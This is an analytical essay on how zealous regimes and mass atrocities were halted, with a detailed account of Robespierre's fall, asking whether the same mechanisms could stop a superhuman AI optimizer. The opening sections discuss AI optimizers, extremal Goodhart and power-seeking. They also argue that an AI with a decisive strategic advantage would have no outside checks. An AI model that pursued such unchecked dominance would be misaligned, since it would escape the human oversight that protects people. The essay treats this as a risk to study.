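# How zealous regimes were halted, and whether the same stops would work on a superhuman optimizer

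## What counts as halting a zealous regime

Since the French Revolution, several governments have killed or starved very large numbers of people for a moral or political ideal, and the best-known ones were all stopped or limited in some way. Colleagues turned on Maximilien Robespierre in 1794 and sent him to the guillotine. The Chinese leadership backed away from the Great Leap Forward, Mao Zedong's crash programme of collective farming and industry, after it led to famine. Allied armies destroyed Nazi Germany, a Vietnamese army drove the Khmer Rouge from power in Cambodia, and Stalin died in office.

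Some of these limits came mostly from the zealot's surroundings, such as a stronger army across the border. Others were weaknesses of the zealot, such as a failing body or a reliance on colleagues who had begun to fear for their lives. The difference matters to people who study the risks of advanced AI, because some of them expect a machine that would pursue one goal as single-mindedly as any revolutionary and far more competently. If the limits worked only because the zealots were human, they give little reason to think anyone could stop such a machine.

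### Zealots and optimizers

A zealous regime is a government that pursues a moral or political ideal with near certainty and accepts mass harm in pursuing it. Governments can also accept mass harm without such an ideal. *How Mass Atrocities End* (de Waal, Meierhenrich and Conley-Zilkic, 2012) reports that the Guatemalan armed forces killed some 100,000 to 150,000 Maya between 1981 and 1983. They did so mainly to win a war against guerrillas and were not trying to create a perfect society. According to the Open University's *Two concepts of freedom*, the philosopher Isaiah Berlin thought that atrocities have often followed from the belief that all differences between human goals can eventually be reconciled. Someone who believes this can treat almost any harm as temporary.

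Real governments fit the definition to varying degrees. *Genocide and the canon of historical tragedy*, an essay from a Social Science Research Council forum on how genocides end, reviews nineteen episodes of mass killing and finds mixed motives in all of them. It says communist states mostly used violence as a means to power and to remaking society, whereas for the Nazis violence was an end in itself. A government that kills as a means may stop once it has what it wanted or another means looks easier, but a government whose goal is killing has neither reason to stop. As de Waal and colleagues point out, the Nazi and Rwandan regimes ranked extermination level with their own survival or above it, and took resources from their wars to carry it out. Both stopped only when they were overthrown.

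An optimizer is an agent that searches for the actions that best achieve a fixed goal. *Risks from Learned Optimization in Advanced Machine Learning Systems* (Hubinger, van Merwijk and colleagues, 2019) gives the usual technical definition, which is that a system is an optimizer if it internally searches possible outputs or plans for ones that score high on an objective represented inside it. Behaviour alone doesn't show whether a system is an optimizer. A bottle cap keeps water in a bottle without searching for anything, and the optimizer is the person who designed it. A superhuman optimizer is an AI optimizer that outperforms people and their institutions at nearly every task that matters for power. It is a limiting case and does not describe any existing system.

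Writers compare zealots with optimizers because both pursue one goal past the point where other people object. In *EA is about maximization, and maximization is perilous*, Holden Karnofsky (2022) discussed effective altruism, a movement that tries to do as much good as possible. He warned that maximizing one thing means putting everything else aside, which is a terrible idea unless you are really sure you have picked the right thing, and he noted the similarity to worries about AI. In *An Even Deeper Atheism*, the philosopher Joe Carlsmith (2024) describes a mechanism behind such worries, known as extremal Goodhart. Two slightly different goals can lead to much the same actions in every familiar situation. A hard enough search also covers unfamiliar situations, where the two goals may diverge so far that a top score on one is no evidence about the other. For example, a ministry that wants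 a well-fed country might judge itself by tonnes of grain collected. Better seed and better roads serve both goals for a while, but if the ministry keeps trying to raise the number, its collectors start taking the grain that farmers need for next year's planting.

Carlsmith does not think this argument is airtight, and he points out that, taken at full strength, it would condemn most humans as well as most machines. It is also unsettled how closely AI systems will resemble the optimizer. In a companion essay, *When "Yang" Goes Wrong* (2024), he calls the claim that smart agents will converge on dangerous power-seeking one of the weaker parts of the case for AI risk. An agent that benefits little from extra resources, or whose goals have a time limit, has much less to gain by ruling everyone. In experiments reported in *The Hot Mess of AI*, Hägele, Gema and colleagues (2026) split AI models'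 errors into bias, which is consistent in direction, and variance, which is scatter between runs. They think future AIs are more likely to cause occasional accidents through erratic misbehaviour than to pursue a wrong goal consistently. How incoherence changed with model size depended on the experiment, so this is a reason to doubt the forecast of a superhuman optimizer, but it doesn't help answer how one could be stopped.

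Unlike a superhuman optimizer, a human zealot is mortal, needs helpers, and can be mistaken about the world. The need for helpers appears throughout the SSRC survey. In every episode, an army or a militarized security force did most of the killing. Soldiers who obeyed at first sometimes grew disgusted or tired, so perpetrators repeatedly found they needed special units from outside the regular army. Karnofsky makes a related point about effective altruists, a far more benign group. He argues that their moderation and mixed values keep them out of trouble, because the idea of maximizing has no built-in limit.

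A regime can be mistaken about the facts or about what to aim for. Eliezer Yudkowsky and Nate Soares, who argue that superhuman AI would probably kill everyone, separate these two kinds of error in *More on Intelligence as Prediction and Steering*, an online supplement to their 2025 book. Prediction means anticipating what will happen, and steering means bringing about a chosen outcome. Minds that predict well tend to agree about what will happen, because predictions can be checked against events. They may still choose different outcomes, because there is no comparable check on goals. A ruler who became much cleverer would tend to stop believing false harvest reports, but could keep a monstrous idea of the good society.

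### The killing, the leader and the regime

When people say that a tyranny ended they may mean that the killing stopped, that the leader fell or that the regime fell. Any of these can happen without the others:

- The killing stops: Mengistu Haile Mariam called off Ethiopia's Red Terror of 1977–78 once it had crushed the urban revolt against him, and he stayed in power.
- The leader falls: Robespierre lost his head, and the assembly that had turned on him went on governing France.
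- The regime falls: the Khmer Rouge lost the Cambodian state to the Vietnamese army, though considerable violence followed.

De Waal and colleagues similarly separate genocidal acts, such as a single massacre, from campaigns and from regimes. This helps avoid crediting the wrong cause for an ending. In East Pakistan, now Bangladesh, most of the targeted killing had stopped some months before India invaded in 1971, partly because Pakistan's leaders disagreed among themselves. The invasion made the ending final, but it could not have caused the earlier decline. In Rwanda, the great majority of the massacres took place in the first three weeks of the genocide, well before the rebels won.

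The scheme also separates endings from pauses. De Waal and colleagues use "respite" for cases in which a regime finishes one campaign but keeps the means to carry out another. Saddam Hussein's government ended the Anfal, its campaign against the Iraqi Kurds, when it had met its military objectives, and later turned on the Marsh Arabs. Killing can also continue after a regime falls. Tanzania's army led the overthrow of Idi Amin in Uganda in 1979, and many Ugandans consider the conflict that followed worse than his dictatorship.

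A regime has halted for good only if the harm has ended and those in charge have lost either the ability or the will to restart it. Few historical endings meet that standard on the day they happen. Stalin's terror, for example, looked finished several times before 1953.

### The ways a regime stops

A stopping mechanism is the process that ended a regime, its leader's rule or its campaign of harm. Most cases involve one or more of five:

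- Removal by insiders. Every ruler has a ruling coalition, the people whose cooperation he needs to stay in power, such as colleagues, officers and police chiefs. Some of them turn on him.
- Defeat by outsiders. A foreign army or a rebel force at home takes the country, as the Rwandese Patriotic Front took Rwanda in 1994. "Outsiders" here are people outside the ruling coalition, whatever passport they hold.
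- Retreat by the leadership. The people in charge keep power and give up the campaign. Sudan's government did this in the Nuba Mountains after 1992, when army officers who wanted only to contain a rebellion prevailed over party cadres who wanted to remake the Nuba people altogether.
- Death and succession. The leader dies in office and the heirs choose another course.
- Exhaustion of means. Soldiers, money or food run out. Siad Barre's onslaught on the Isaaq clans of northwest Somalia, which peaked in 1988, ended as his army wore down and units mutinied.

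In *How very massive atrocities end*, Conley and Hazlett (2021) classify one large group of retreats as strategic shifts, in which perpetrators keep power but turn to means other than mass killing. *New Dataset and Typology*, the World Peace Foundation's summary of their article, lists causes that include rising costs, failure to reach the goal, and changes of power or preference inside the perpetrating organisation. A strategic shift need not involve a change of conviction, since the perpetrators go on pursuing the same goal.

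An atrocity that ends because its perpetrators have achieved their aim has not been halted. Conley and Hazlett say that such atrocities ended as planned. German generals wound down the destruction of the Herero in Namibia, which began in 1904, mainly because they considered the job done, although an outcry in Germany helped change the policy for survivors from killing to internment. Burundi's government killed for three months in 1972 and then apparently also considered the job done. A Guatemalan military leader expressed the same view with the words "killed them enough". These cases reveal no weakness that others could exploit. An optimizer that stopped because it had finished would not have been halted either.

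Flight fits none of these headings well. Most of the Somali Bantu escaped to Kenya from the militias that were killing them and seizing their land. That saved lives, and de Waal and colleagues reasonably count it as an ending for the victims, but the militias kept the land and all their power to kill.

Several mechanisms usually work together. In the Nuba Mountains, the split in the government coincided with a tired army, public discontent in the north and armed resistance by the Nuba. In Bosnia in 1995, NATO bombed the Bosnian Serb forces, Croat and Bosnian government troops went on the offensive, and the Bosnian Serb leaders fell out with their patron in Belgrade. By then the Bosnian Serb leaders had also achieved much of what they set out to do, and the peace settlement let them keep the core of it. Classifying such a case under a single mechanism requires a judgement about which cause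 mattered most.

### What had to be true of the zealot

Applying these cases to a different kind of zealot requires asking what had to be true of the zealot in each case for the stop to work. A vulnerability is a feature of the zealot without which the stop would have failed. One can look for a vulnerability by imagining the same events without that feature.

A leader's death in office halts a zealous regime only if his drive and authority do not pass intact to a successor. On the SSRC account, Stalin could begin and end campaigns of terror at will. Dissent within the leadership was impossible, and he faced neither organised resistance at home nor effective opposition abroad. His death brought the campaigns to a definite end, but an heir with the same aims and the same grip on the party could have gone on using the same police and camps. This kind of halt therefore depends on two vulnerabilities,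 mortality and imperfect succession. A zealot that could hand on its goals exactly would lack the second, even if each holder of power wore out in turn.

The test identifies what was necessary for a stop, which may not have been enough to bring one about. All tyrants were mortal, for example, but many outlived their victims. The test also gives an unclear answer where two stops were under way at once. If divisions among Pakistan's generals would have ended the killing in the east without an invasion, and India's army would have ended it without those divisions, then neither the divisions nor the regime's vulnerability to invasion was strictly necessary. Evidence on motives is also often thin. The SSRC essay says scholars know remarkably little about why perpetrators decided to stop, so researchers must often infer what a regime could not withstand from the timing.

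### The selection problem

Conley and Hazlett observe that mass atrocities are hard to stop and yet "do eventually stop". That is true of the 43 cases they study, but how they chose those cases matters. They included atrocities since 1945 with at least 50,000 civilian deaths, a threshold they set to ensure enough data, and they say their findings apply only to the worst atrocities. The threshold excludes killing that somebody stopped early, and those cases may include the most effective stops. The starting date excludes the Ukrainian famine of 1932–33 and most of the colonial exterminations, many of which ended because the settlers had got what they wanted. De Waal and colleagues object to a cruder form of this selection problem, in which writers generalise from the Holocaust and Rwanda and conclude that a genocide ends either in the destruction of its victims or in rescue by a foreign army.

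More cases would help with all of that, but they would not fix another gap, which comes from who collects them. Everyone who studies fallen regimes lives in a world that outlasted them. If a zealous regime had beaten every rival and achieved lock-in, a state in which its values had become very unlikely ever to change, no independent historian would be left to record it. A list drawn up by free historians will therefore contain no such regime whether the chance of one was one in a thousand or one in three, so its absence is not evidence either way.

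The distortion is probably small for past regimes. Outsiders would notice a government that made itself permanent in a single country, as they notice North Korea, and Pol Pot's Cambodia was never a candidate to rule the world. The pattern is harder to extend to an actor that might be one. Every regime defeated from outside had neighbours with armies and their own reasons to use them. An AI with a decisive strategic advantage, meaning a lead large enough for one actor to dominate all others, would have no such neighbours, so the past rate of outside defeats would be very weak evidence about its chances of being defeated.

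## How often each kind of ending occurs

Most of the worst mass killings since 1945 stopped without anyone defeating the killers in war. Conley and Hazlett sorted the endings of their 43 atrocities into three types:

| Ending | Cases | Share | Example |
|---|---|---|---|
| As planned: the perpetrators achieved their aims | 16 | 37% | Chinese communists' consolidation of power, 1947–53 |
| Strategic shift: they kept power and turned to other means | 16 | 37% | Equatorial Guinea, 1979 |
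| Defeat: an armed opponent beat them | 11 | 26% | Cambodia under the Khmer Rouge, 1979 |

Atrocities that ended as planned do not count as halts. Of the 27 others, about three in five ended through strategic shifts.

### The rules behind the count

The figures depend on how Tufts University's *Introducing the case studies* dates an atrocity. An atrocity begins in the first year that a perpetrator kills at least 5,000 civilians or prisoners of war within one country. It ends in the last such year, if the next two years fall below that threshold. If a different group kills more than 5,000 people during those two years, that counts as a new atrocity. The researchers included colonial wars and killings by rebels, and looked for the lowest credible estimate of the dead.

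Under these rules, a government that cut its killing from 50,000 people a year to 4,000 would count as having ended its atrocity, even if it could start again. China appears twice in Tufts University's *List of Cases*, once for the communists' seizure and consolidation of power and once for the Cultural Revolution, and Mao led the party through both. Suharto in Indonesia and Mengistu in Ethiopia could also have resumed killing at any point, according to the SSRC essay. The 43 endings are therefore endings of campaigns, and some of the regimes responsible lasted many more years.

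Atrocities that ended as planned lasted 3.9 years on average, according to the World Peace Foundation, while those that ended in a shift or defeat lasted 7.3 years. The stops therefore tended to come late, after nearly twice the time that successful perpetrators typically needed. Perpetrators with an overwhelming advantage may finish quickly, while those who meet resistance get bogged down and give their opponents time to organise, but the averages cannot confirm this explanation.

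A success rate for armed resistance would require a count of all attempts, including the failures, which the 26 per cent does not include. Many perpetrators who achieved their aims also faced armed opponents. Guatemala's guerrillas, for instance, fought the army throughout its assault on the Maya but could not protect them.

Foreign armies ended few of these atrocities. Conley and Hazlett attribute only four endings mainly to armed foreign intervention, and three of those involved a change of regime. They attribute none to a neutral peacekeeping mission. Domestic forces must therefore have been mainly responsible for at least seven of the eleven defeats. One was the defeat of Milton Obote's second government in Uganda, which Tufts University attributes to domestic rebels. The rebels fought Obote's army to a standstill, though de Waal and colleagues note that they were also lucky that a helicopter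 accident killed his able chief of staff. Foreign governments more often helped end atrocities by encouraging a change of policy than by intervening with force.

### Why more perpetrators now change course

The share of atrocities that end as planned has fallen in recent decades, and the share that end in a strategic shift has risen by about as much. The share that end in defeat has stayed roughly level. De Waal and colleagues date the change to the mid-1980s. Conley worked on both projects, so their finding is not independent confirmation, but their case studies help explain the trend.

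Burundi shows the change within one country. In the 1970s and 1980s its Tutsi-dominated army answered Hutu attacks with overwhelming force, and the killing subsided once the army regained control. After 1993 the Hutu opposition grew strong enough to hold territory. The war reached a stalemate, and foreign governments applied pressure. Both sides took the genocide in neighboring Rwanda as a warning, and some leaders on each side found that they gained more from moderation than from extremism.

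The World Peace Foundation sees the trend as good news because it suggests that outsiders can make killing more damaging to perpetrators and strengthen moderates. But de Waal and colleagues say in a briefing on the project's 2016 book that strong authoritarian states used to be the most likely perpetrators, and that the greatest danger now comes from states that are neither fully authoritarian nor democratic. Democratisation, mediation and the spread of human rights contributed to the change, but so did perpetrators' declining ability to finish a campaign by force. If shifts became more common partly because perpetrators became weaker, the trend offers little reassurance about a strong perpetrator.

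### How firm the categories are

Conley and Hazlett recorded a second coding for nine of the 43 cases because they thought another analyst might reasonably choose a different type of ending. That is a lot of doubt for a dataset of this size. If three cases moved from strategic shift to defeat, defeat would become the more common of the two.

Equatorial Guinea is one of the nine. Its first president, Francisco Macías Nguema, purged ten of his original twelve cabinet ministers and ordered many executions. Tufts University's *Equatorial Guinea* recounts that in June 1979 the regime executed eleven National Guard officers, including a brother of Teodoro Obiang, who was Macías's nephew and vice minister of defence. Obiang launched a coup, about 400 people died in two weeks of bloodshed, and the regime's killings stopped as soon as Macías fell. Conley and Hazlett code this as a strategic shift,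 because the coup came from inside the regime and brought a more moderate leader to power, and give defeat as their second coding.

Neither label fits well, because insiders removed the leader. The three types do not separate removal by insiders from a retreat by the leadership or a leader's death. All of these can count as strategic shifts, although the dataset has a separate field for a change of leader by coup, natural death or democratic means. Some of the 16 shifts therefore involved the loss of a leader, so they should not all be read as cases where the leadership changed its mind.

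The case also may not meet the threshold for inclusion. Most estimates of the deaths under Macías range from 20,000 to 50,000, so he qualifies only at the top of that range or on the higher figures that some sources give.

Some endings coded "as planned" were untidy. Tufts University's *China* puts the deaths between 1947 and 1953 at roughly 3.5 million, mostly in the land reform and a campaign against supposed counter-revolutionaries. For that campaign, Mao set quotas for how many people each province should kill, and local officials sometimes exceeded them. When provincial leaders tried to suspend the killing in April 1951, local officials sped up to kill as many people as possible before they had to stop. Alarmed, Mao called a national conference the next month, which led to stricter criteria for executions. The coding is defensible because the party had largely got what it wanted, but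 the campaign slowed when it did partly because Mao was losing control of local officials.

### A second survey

Bellamy (2015), in *When states go bad*, studied mass killings by states since 1945 and found that around half ended only when the perpetrators decided to stop, usually because they had accomplished their goals. That half includes some who stopped for other reasons, whereas Conley and Hazlett's 37 per cent covers only perpetrators who succeeded. If "usually" means more than half the time, between about a quarter and a half of the perpetrators in Bellamy's study succeeded, a range that includes 37 per cent.

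The surveys also cover different sets of killings. Bellamy left out those by rebels and militias, who probably have less chance of finishing a campaign than a government with an army and a police force. The Early Warning Project, which forecasts mass killings, uses a lower threshold than Conley and Hazlett. It counts any episode in which an armed group deliberately kills 1,000 or more civilians within a year because they belong to a particular group. A list built on that definition would include many smaller campaigns that Conley and Hazlett exclude, and its mix of endings might be quite different.

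Bellamy agrees with Conley and Hazlett that foreign armed intervention is extremely rare, and draws uncomfortable advice from this. Arming rebels may lead to a long civil war with atrocities of its own, even if it feels right. Guaranteeing the perpetrators' core interests may feel immoral but save lives. Such a bargain has little to offer a regime whose goal is the killing itself rather than something like security or office.

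### Few zealots, and one large omission

The 43 atrocities include the Korean War, the Vietnam War, the American bombing of Cambodia, the partition of India and several wars of independence. Many of the perpetrators wanted to win a war or hold territory, and had no plan to perfect society.

Perhaps five cases closely fit the description of a zealous regime: the two Chinese ones, Ethiopia under Mengistu, Cambodia under the Khmer Rouge, and Rwanda. Conley and Hazlett say that the first Chinese atrocity and the Ethiopian one ended as planned. De Waal and colleagues likewise list the Cultural Revolution among campaigns that perpetrators stopped once they had met their goals. Armed opponents ended the other two, from abroad in Cambodia and from within in Rwanda. In this rough selection, no zealous leadership gave up its campaign mainly because of pressure. Sudan might be a partial exception because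 its government abandoned its attempt to remake the Nuba, but that campaign was only part of a long civil war.

The most important exception would be the Great Leap Forward, whose leaders backed away from a policy that was starving the country, but it is not in the dataset. The Tufts page on China's earlier atrocity refers readers to a separate case study of the Great Leap, though the list of cases does not include one.

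The researchers probably left the famine out because they count hunger deaths only among people whom a perpetrator held under direct control and denied the means to survive, which excludes most famine deaths. The famine's size cannot be the reason. The World Peace Foundation's *Mao’s Great Leap Forward Famine in Perspective* gives a death toll of 10.3 million for Sichuan province alone, about two hundred times the threshold, and describes the famine as man-made.

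Tufts University's *Ethiopia* illustrates the rule. Estimates of the deaths in the famine of the mid-1980s run from 275,000 to 367,000, but the researchers counted only the 50,000 or so people who died because the government had forcibly resettled them. Without those deaths, Ethiopia would not be in the dataset, because the usual estimate for the Red Terror, 10,000 to 20,000, is too low to qualify. Including them also moves the end of the atrocity from 1978, when the terror in the capital had subsided, to 1985.

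A similar rule would exclude most of the Great Leap's victims, although villagers whose food the state controlled arguably met the test. The rule removes the best-known case of a zealous leadership reversing itself. Anyone relying on the dataset alone would therefore underestimate how often zealots retreat, and it includes so few zealots that one more case would noticeably change the rate.

Even the overall shares are imprecise. If we treat the 43 atrocities as a sample of what such perpetrators tend to do, the usual confidence interval for the share that ended in defeat runs from about 15 to 40 per cent. A percentage based on only the five zealous regimes would mean almost nothing.

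### The same events can start a killing

A failed coup in March 1969 set off the killing in Equatorial Guinea, and a later coup ended it. Similarly, the Rwandese Patriotic Front ended the genocide in Rwanda in 1994, but de Waal and colleagues think its invasion four years earlier arguably helped to radicalise the Hutu leaders who later endorsed mass killing.

*Triggers of State-Led Mass Killing* (Chesler and Verdeja, 2025) tested seven possible triggers across all countries between 1989 and 2017: government losses in battle, killings of civilians by rebels, conflict spilling over from elsewhere, violent protest, nonviolent protest, attempted coups and successful coups. It used event coincidence analysis, which checks whether one kind of event follows another more often than chance would produce. Heavy battlefield losses and successful coups were the most powerful and consistent triggers,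 especially in unstable autocracies with little rule of law. Violent protest had a weak effect in autocracies, and nonviolent protest generally had none.

Two of the main ways to stop a murderous regime, defeating its army and overthrowing its leader, are also the events most likely to set off a mass killing. Chesler and Verdeja studied how killings begin, so their findings don't show that a coup against a regime already engaged in mass killing will usually make things worse. A government that has not yet turned to massacre has more room to escalate than one already killing as fast as it can. But the surveys of endings count only the atrocities that coups and defeats ended, and an accurate assessment of them as remedies would also have to count the atrocities they started.

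Civilian resistance also has mixed effects. Chenoweth and Perkoski (2020), in *A Source of Escalation or a Source of Restraint?*, compared how mass killings by states unfolded once they had begun. Where churches, unions and other civic groups were active and independent of the government, the killings were shorter but tended to be deadlier, particularly in very unequal societies. Independent groups can shelter people and spread information, but they also show the government whom to target, and groups close to the state may join in. In Rwanda, some churches slowed the killing by refusing to cooperate, while others helped to organise it. A shorter campaign is therefore not necessarily less deadly, which limits what can be concluded from the average durations of different endings.

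Some writers on long-term risk make the stronger claim that popular protest has never toppled one of the most totalitarian regimes. Chenoweth and Perkoski's results suggest this may be because such regimes destroy the independent groups that could organise a protest. The claim is hard to test because a regime that lets large crowds gather has already relaxed its control, so it may no longer count as one of the most totalitarian.

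### Zeal or power

The same writers argue that fanaticism deserves special attention because of the share of deaths it has helped cause. By their tally, 116 episodes of mass violence since 1800 killed more than 100,000 people each and 266 million in all. The ten worst account for 181 million, or 68 per cent. They judge that ideological fanaticism was among the most important causes of eight of the ten. The exceptions are King Leopold's rule in the Congo, which they attribute mainly to greed, and the First World War, which they attribute mainly to rivalry between states.

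The death tolls are uncertain, and some of the groupings are debatable. For example, the Second World War takes up three of the ten places, all counted among the eight fanatical entries. Treating it as one event would leave six fanatical entries out of eight, and the final count would depend on the next two atrocities added to the list. The tally also leaves out accidental famines, so whether the Great Leap Forward belongs in it depends on how far its leaders intended the deaths. None of this overturns the general finding that zealots have been responsible for a large share of the killing.

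Critics reply that conquerors need no ideology. The Mongols wanted an empire and did not have to think their enemies were evil. European colonisers killed on a vast scale because they had much better weapons than the people whose land they took. On this view, the underlying cause is an imbalance of power, and the remedy is to make sure potential victims can fight back.

Defenders of the fanaticism argument answer that an imbalance can also keep the peace, since rivals of similar strength fight costly wars while a much weaker side tends to submit or lose quickly. They say the period of American dominance between about 1990 and 2015 was unusually peaceful, and conclude that the values of whoever holds power matter most. The example is weakened by the Rwandan genocide, two wars in Congo and the killings in Darfur, which all fall within those years and are among Conley and Hazlett's 43. The critics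 add that a dominant power's values can change, so its good intentions may not last.

The evidence on endings gives the critics some support. De Waal and colleagues found that the perpetrators in their case studies mostly wanted to gain or consolidate power, and that before the 1990s they usually stopped once they had done so by overwhelming force. Zeal still affects how a regime can be stopped. No bargain over power would have satisfied the Nazi or Rwandan regime, so only force could stop them. Force requires a strong enough opponent, so a zealot with overwhelming power would be hard to stop by either bargaining or force.

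## Thermidor: colleagues turn on Robespierre

Robespierre never had overwhelming power. He could send rivals to the guillotine only while enough of his colleagues agreed, and on 27 July 1794 they turned against him. Historians often call his fall Thermidor because it happened on 9 Thermidor of Year II in the revolutionary calendar.

### Who held power in Paris

France's highest authority was the National Convention, a parliament of 749 deputies elected by French men in 1792. It needed only 200 deputies for a quorum, as Scurr noted in *The men of blood get their comeuppance in Revolutionary France* (2021), so it could keep working with dozens of deputies in prison and many more away in the provinces. It left daily government to the Committee of Public Safety, about a dozen of its own members, and political policing to the Committee of General Security. Robespierre dominated the Committee of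 Public Safety but held no rank above its other members. His allies ran the separate city government of Paris, the Commune, which could call out armed men from the city's 48 districts, known as sections. Each section had its own assembly and its own part-time soldiers in the National Guard. Militants from the sections, known as sans-culottes, had helped overthrow the king in 1792 and forced the Convention to expel a group of deputies in 1793. By 1794 most of them supported both the Convention and the Commune, which was easy as long as the two agreed.

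### Seven weeks of growing fear

On 10 June 1794 (22 Prairial), Robespierre and his allies pushed a new law on political trials through the Convention. The law, reproduced by Exploring the French Revolution as *The Law of 22 Prairial Year II (10 June 1794)*, made death the only penalty in the Revolutionary Tribunal, the court for political crimes. It let jurors convict on "moral" proof without material evidence, and it denied defence counsel to accused conspirators. The "enemies of the people" now included anyone who had tried to spread discouragement or deprave morals. According to the scholarly article *The Law of 22 Prairial*, the court sentenced 1,400 people to death in the next seven weeks, nearly thirty a day.

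The new law also worried deputies because it cancelled any earlier law that conflicted with it, and so might have cancelled the rule that no deputy could be sent to the Tribunal without a vote of the Convention. The next day, when no member of the Committee of Public Safety was in the hall, the deputies put on record that they had not given up this protection. On 12 June Robespierre and his ally Georges Couthon returned to complain of slander, and they got the Convention to withdraw the statement's preamble, which called the protection an inalienable right.

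*Discussion sur le décret rapportant le considérant inséré dans le décret* (Couthon, Bourdon and colleagues, 1976) records the debate. Robespierre told the deputies that the Convention now held only two parties, patriots and hypocritical counter-revolutionaries. Someone shouted at him to name the guilty, and he answered that he would when he had to. He then accused the deputy Jean-Lambert Tallien of constantly talking about the guillotine as if it concerned him. Jacques-Nicolas Billaud-Varenne, another member of the Committee, called Tallien a liar. Six weeks later Billaud-Varenne and Tallien attacked Robespierre together.

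On 26 June a French army beat an Austrian-led force at Fleurus, in what is now Belgium. The war had been the main justification for emergency government, and the victory removed much of the danger. But according to the introduction on Exploring the French Revolution, the threats of invasion, civil war and hunger had already eased when Robespierre's allies proposed the law of 22 Prairial. Fleurus made it harder to ignore that executions were speeding up while the emergency receded.

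At a meeting of the two committees three days after the battle, Lazare Carnot, who organised the war effort, reportedly called Robespierre and his closest ally, Louis-Antoine de Saint-Just, ridiculous dictators. Robespierre then largely stopped attending the Committee of Public Safety. He also stayed away from the Convention for about six weeks, though he went on speaking to admiring audiences at the Jacobin Club, the radicals' political society. His colleagues therefore had weeks to talk without him there to defend himself.

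Robespierre returned to the Convention on 26 July, 8 Thermidor, and spoke for two hours. He alleged a conspiracy that reached into the two governing committees, and he called for a purge of both. He criticised three deputies by name and refused to identify the rest. Any deputy with a doubtful record therefore had reason to think he was next, whereas a full list would have reassured everyone who was not on it.

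The Convention voted to print the speech and send it around the country, but reversed the decision after several deputies objected. Robespierre had lost a public vote, and nobody had yet been punished for opposing him. That evening he read the speech again at the Jacobin Club, where members cheered him and drove out Billaud-Varenne and Jean-Marie Collot d'Herbois, two colleagues on the Committee who had opposed the printing.

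### The day and the night

Tallien spent the early hours of 9 Thermidor going from deputy to deputy. He was afraid for himself and for Theresa Cabarrus, the woman he loved, who was in prison on Robespierre's orders and close to trial. The threatened deputies mostly belonged to the Mountain, Robespierre's own radical group, and did not have enough votes. In *9 Thermidor*, an extract from his memoirs, Durand de Maillane describes how they approached the more conservative deputies of the Right, to which he belonged. The request was awkward because these radicals had often demanded the arrest of the Right's members, and Robespierre had protected those members.

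Saint-Just, meanwhile, was writing a speech at the Committee's offices. Collot d'Herbois later told the Convention that Saint-Just had left his colleagues at five in the morning, promising to return at eleven. Saint-Just instead went straight to the Convention and began to speak at about noon.

Tallien interrupted him almost at once. According to a New York Review of Books review of a recent history of the day, Tallien pulled out a dagger and promised to kill Robespierre if the Convention did not order his arrest. Billaud-Varenne took up the attack. For nearly two hours Robespierre tried to answer, while deputies blocked his way to the rostrum and shouted "Down with the tyrant!" He appealed to the Right, and Durand de Maillane recalled that they met him with dead silence. When he complained that he would never get the floor, a deputy replied that Robespierre had not let them hear Georges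 Danton, the popular leader he had sent to the guillotine in April. *Reprise de la discussion, échanges entre représentants et discours de Collot d'Herbois* (Collot d'Herbois, Robespierre and colleagues, 1982), the transcript of part of the session, includes that exchange.

The Convention ordered the arrest of Robespierre, his brother Augustin, and their fellow deputies Saint-Just, Couthon and Philippe Le Bas. The commander of the National Guard, François Hanriot, was loyal to Robespierre, so the governing committees proposed abolishing his post and letting the heads of the Guard's legions command in turn. Inside the hall, the Convention had only a few ushers to enforce the arrests. The arrested men at first refused to obey them, and went down to the bar of the house only after the whole assembly had shouted for it.

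The session ended around four o'clock and the deputies went to dinner, most of them leaving so quickly that they did not know there would be another session that evening (Jones, 2021, *Eating and Aetiology in the Overthrow of Robespierre*). While they ate, the Commune refused to recognise the arrests and called the sections to arms. The Luxembourg prison turned Robespierre away, and city officials took him in. By seven, more than 3,000 armed men stood outside the city hall with most of the artillery in Paris, and the Convention had hardly anyone to defend it.

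The Commune did not attack. Its leaders could not decide between a night assault and waiting for morning, and Hanriot may have lost his nerve. Robespierre barely spoke. He began to sign a call to arms, which survives with only the first two letters of his name.

The Convention acted more quickly. It declared Robespierre, his allies and the leaders of the Commune outlaws, which meant anyone who caught them could have them executed without trial, under legislation Robespierre had promoted. It put Paul Barras, a deputy and former officer, in charge of its forces and sent out posters and messengers. The section assemblies now had to choose between orders from two authorities. The crowd around the city hall began to thin at about ten o'clock, and by midnight few men were left. When one battalion marched off, its commander told an official from the Commune that his men were workers and needed to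 eat.

At two in the morning Barras's men entered the city hall and met little resistance. A bullet, possibly from his own pistol, had broken Robespierre's jaw. The Tribunal only had to confirm his identity, and he was guillotined that evening with 21 others. Over the next two days the victors executed 83 more people, most of them officials of the Commune.

### What the plotters wanted and what Paris did

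The historian Colin Jones reconstructed 9 Thermidor hour by hour in *The Fall of Robespierre*. His main conclusions, set out in *What makes 9 Thermidor a pivotal day in history*, were that the leading plotters did not mean to end the Terror and that ordinary Parisians decided who won.

The plotters' records support the first conclusion. Tallien had led a mission to punish counter-revolutionaries in the provinces, and Collot d'Herbois had overseen mass executions in Lyon. Jones found that most of the ringleaders supported the policies of the Terror and continued them after Robespierre's death. Scurr quotes another deputy, Marc-Antoine Baudot, who recalled, "It wasn't about principles; it was about killing."

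Jones told Katlyn Carter in *24 Hours in Revolutionary Paris* (2022) that nobody could have set out that day to end "the Terror", because the concept was only invented afterwards. This argument is weaker, since people can want to stop executions without having a name for the period. Michel Biard rejects part of Jones's case in his review *Thermidor minute par minute*, but he agrees about the timing. He says Tallien and others came up with the idea of a "system of terror" only in the autumn and then blamed it on the men they had killed.

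The second conclusion contradicts an older account, in which Thermidor was a parliamentary intrigue and the city was indifferent. The intrigue comes from Durand de Maillane, who held that only a decree of the Convention could bring Robespierre down, and whose account more or less ends once the deputies vote for one. Historians then had to explain why Parisians did not save Robespierre, who had been popular with them. Some thought the Terror had numbed people, and others thought people resented the government's attempts to control the sections. A new wage scale, published four days before he fell, also cut many workers' pay and led some of them to protest on the day itself.

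Jones too expected to find apathy when he took up the question in a 2014 article, *The Overthrow of Maximilien Robespierre and the "Indifference" of the People*. Instead, he found large crowds marching against the Commune by midnight, including many committed sans-culottes. Past opinions were a poor guide to which side people took, and men with long records of supporting Robespierre turned out for the Convention. Jones thinks their choices depended heavily on what news had reached them, where they were and what time it was, and towards the end on which side looked like losing.

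The idea that Paris was indifferent suited the winners. According to the New York Review of Books, they first presented the day as a joint victory of the Convention and the people of Paris. By 1795 they were crushing sans-culotte uprisings, and they dropped the people from the story.

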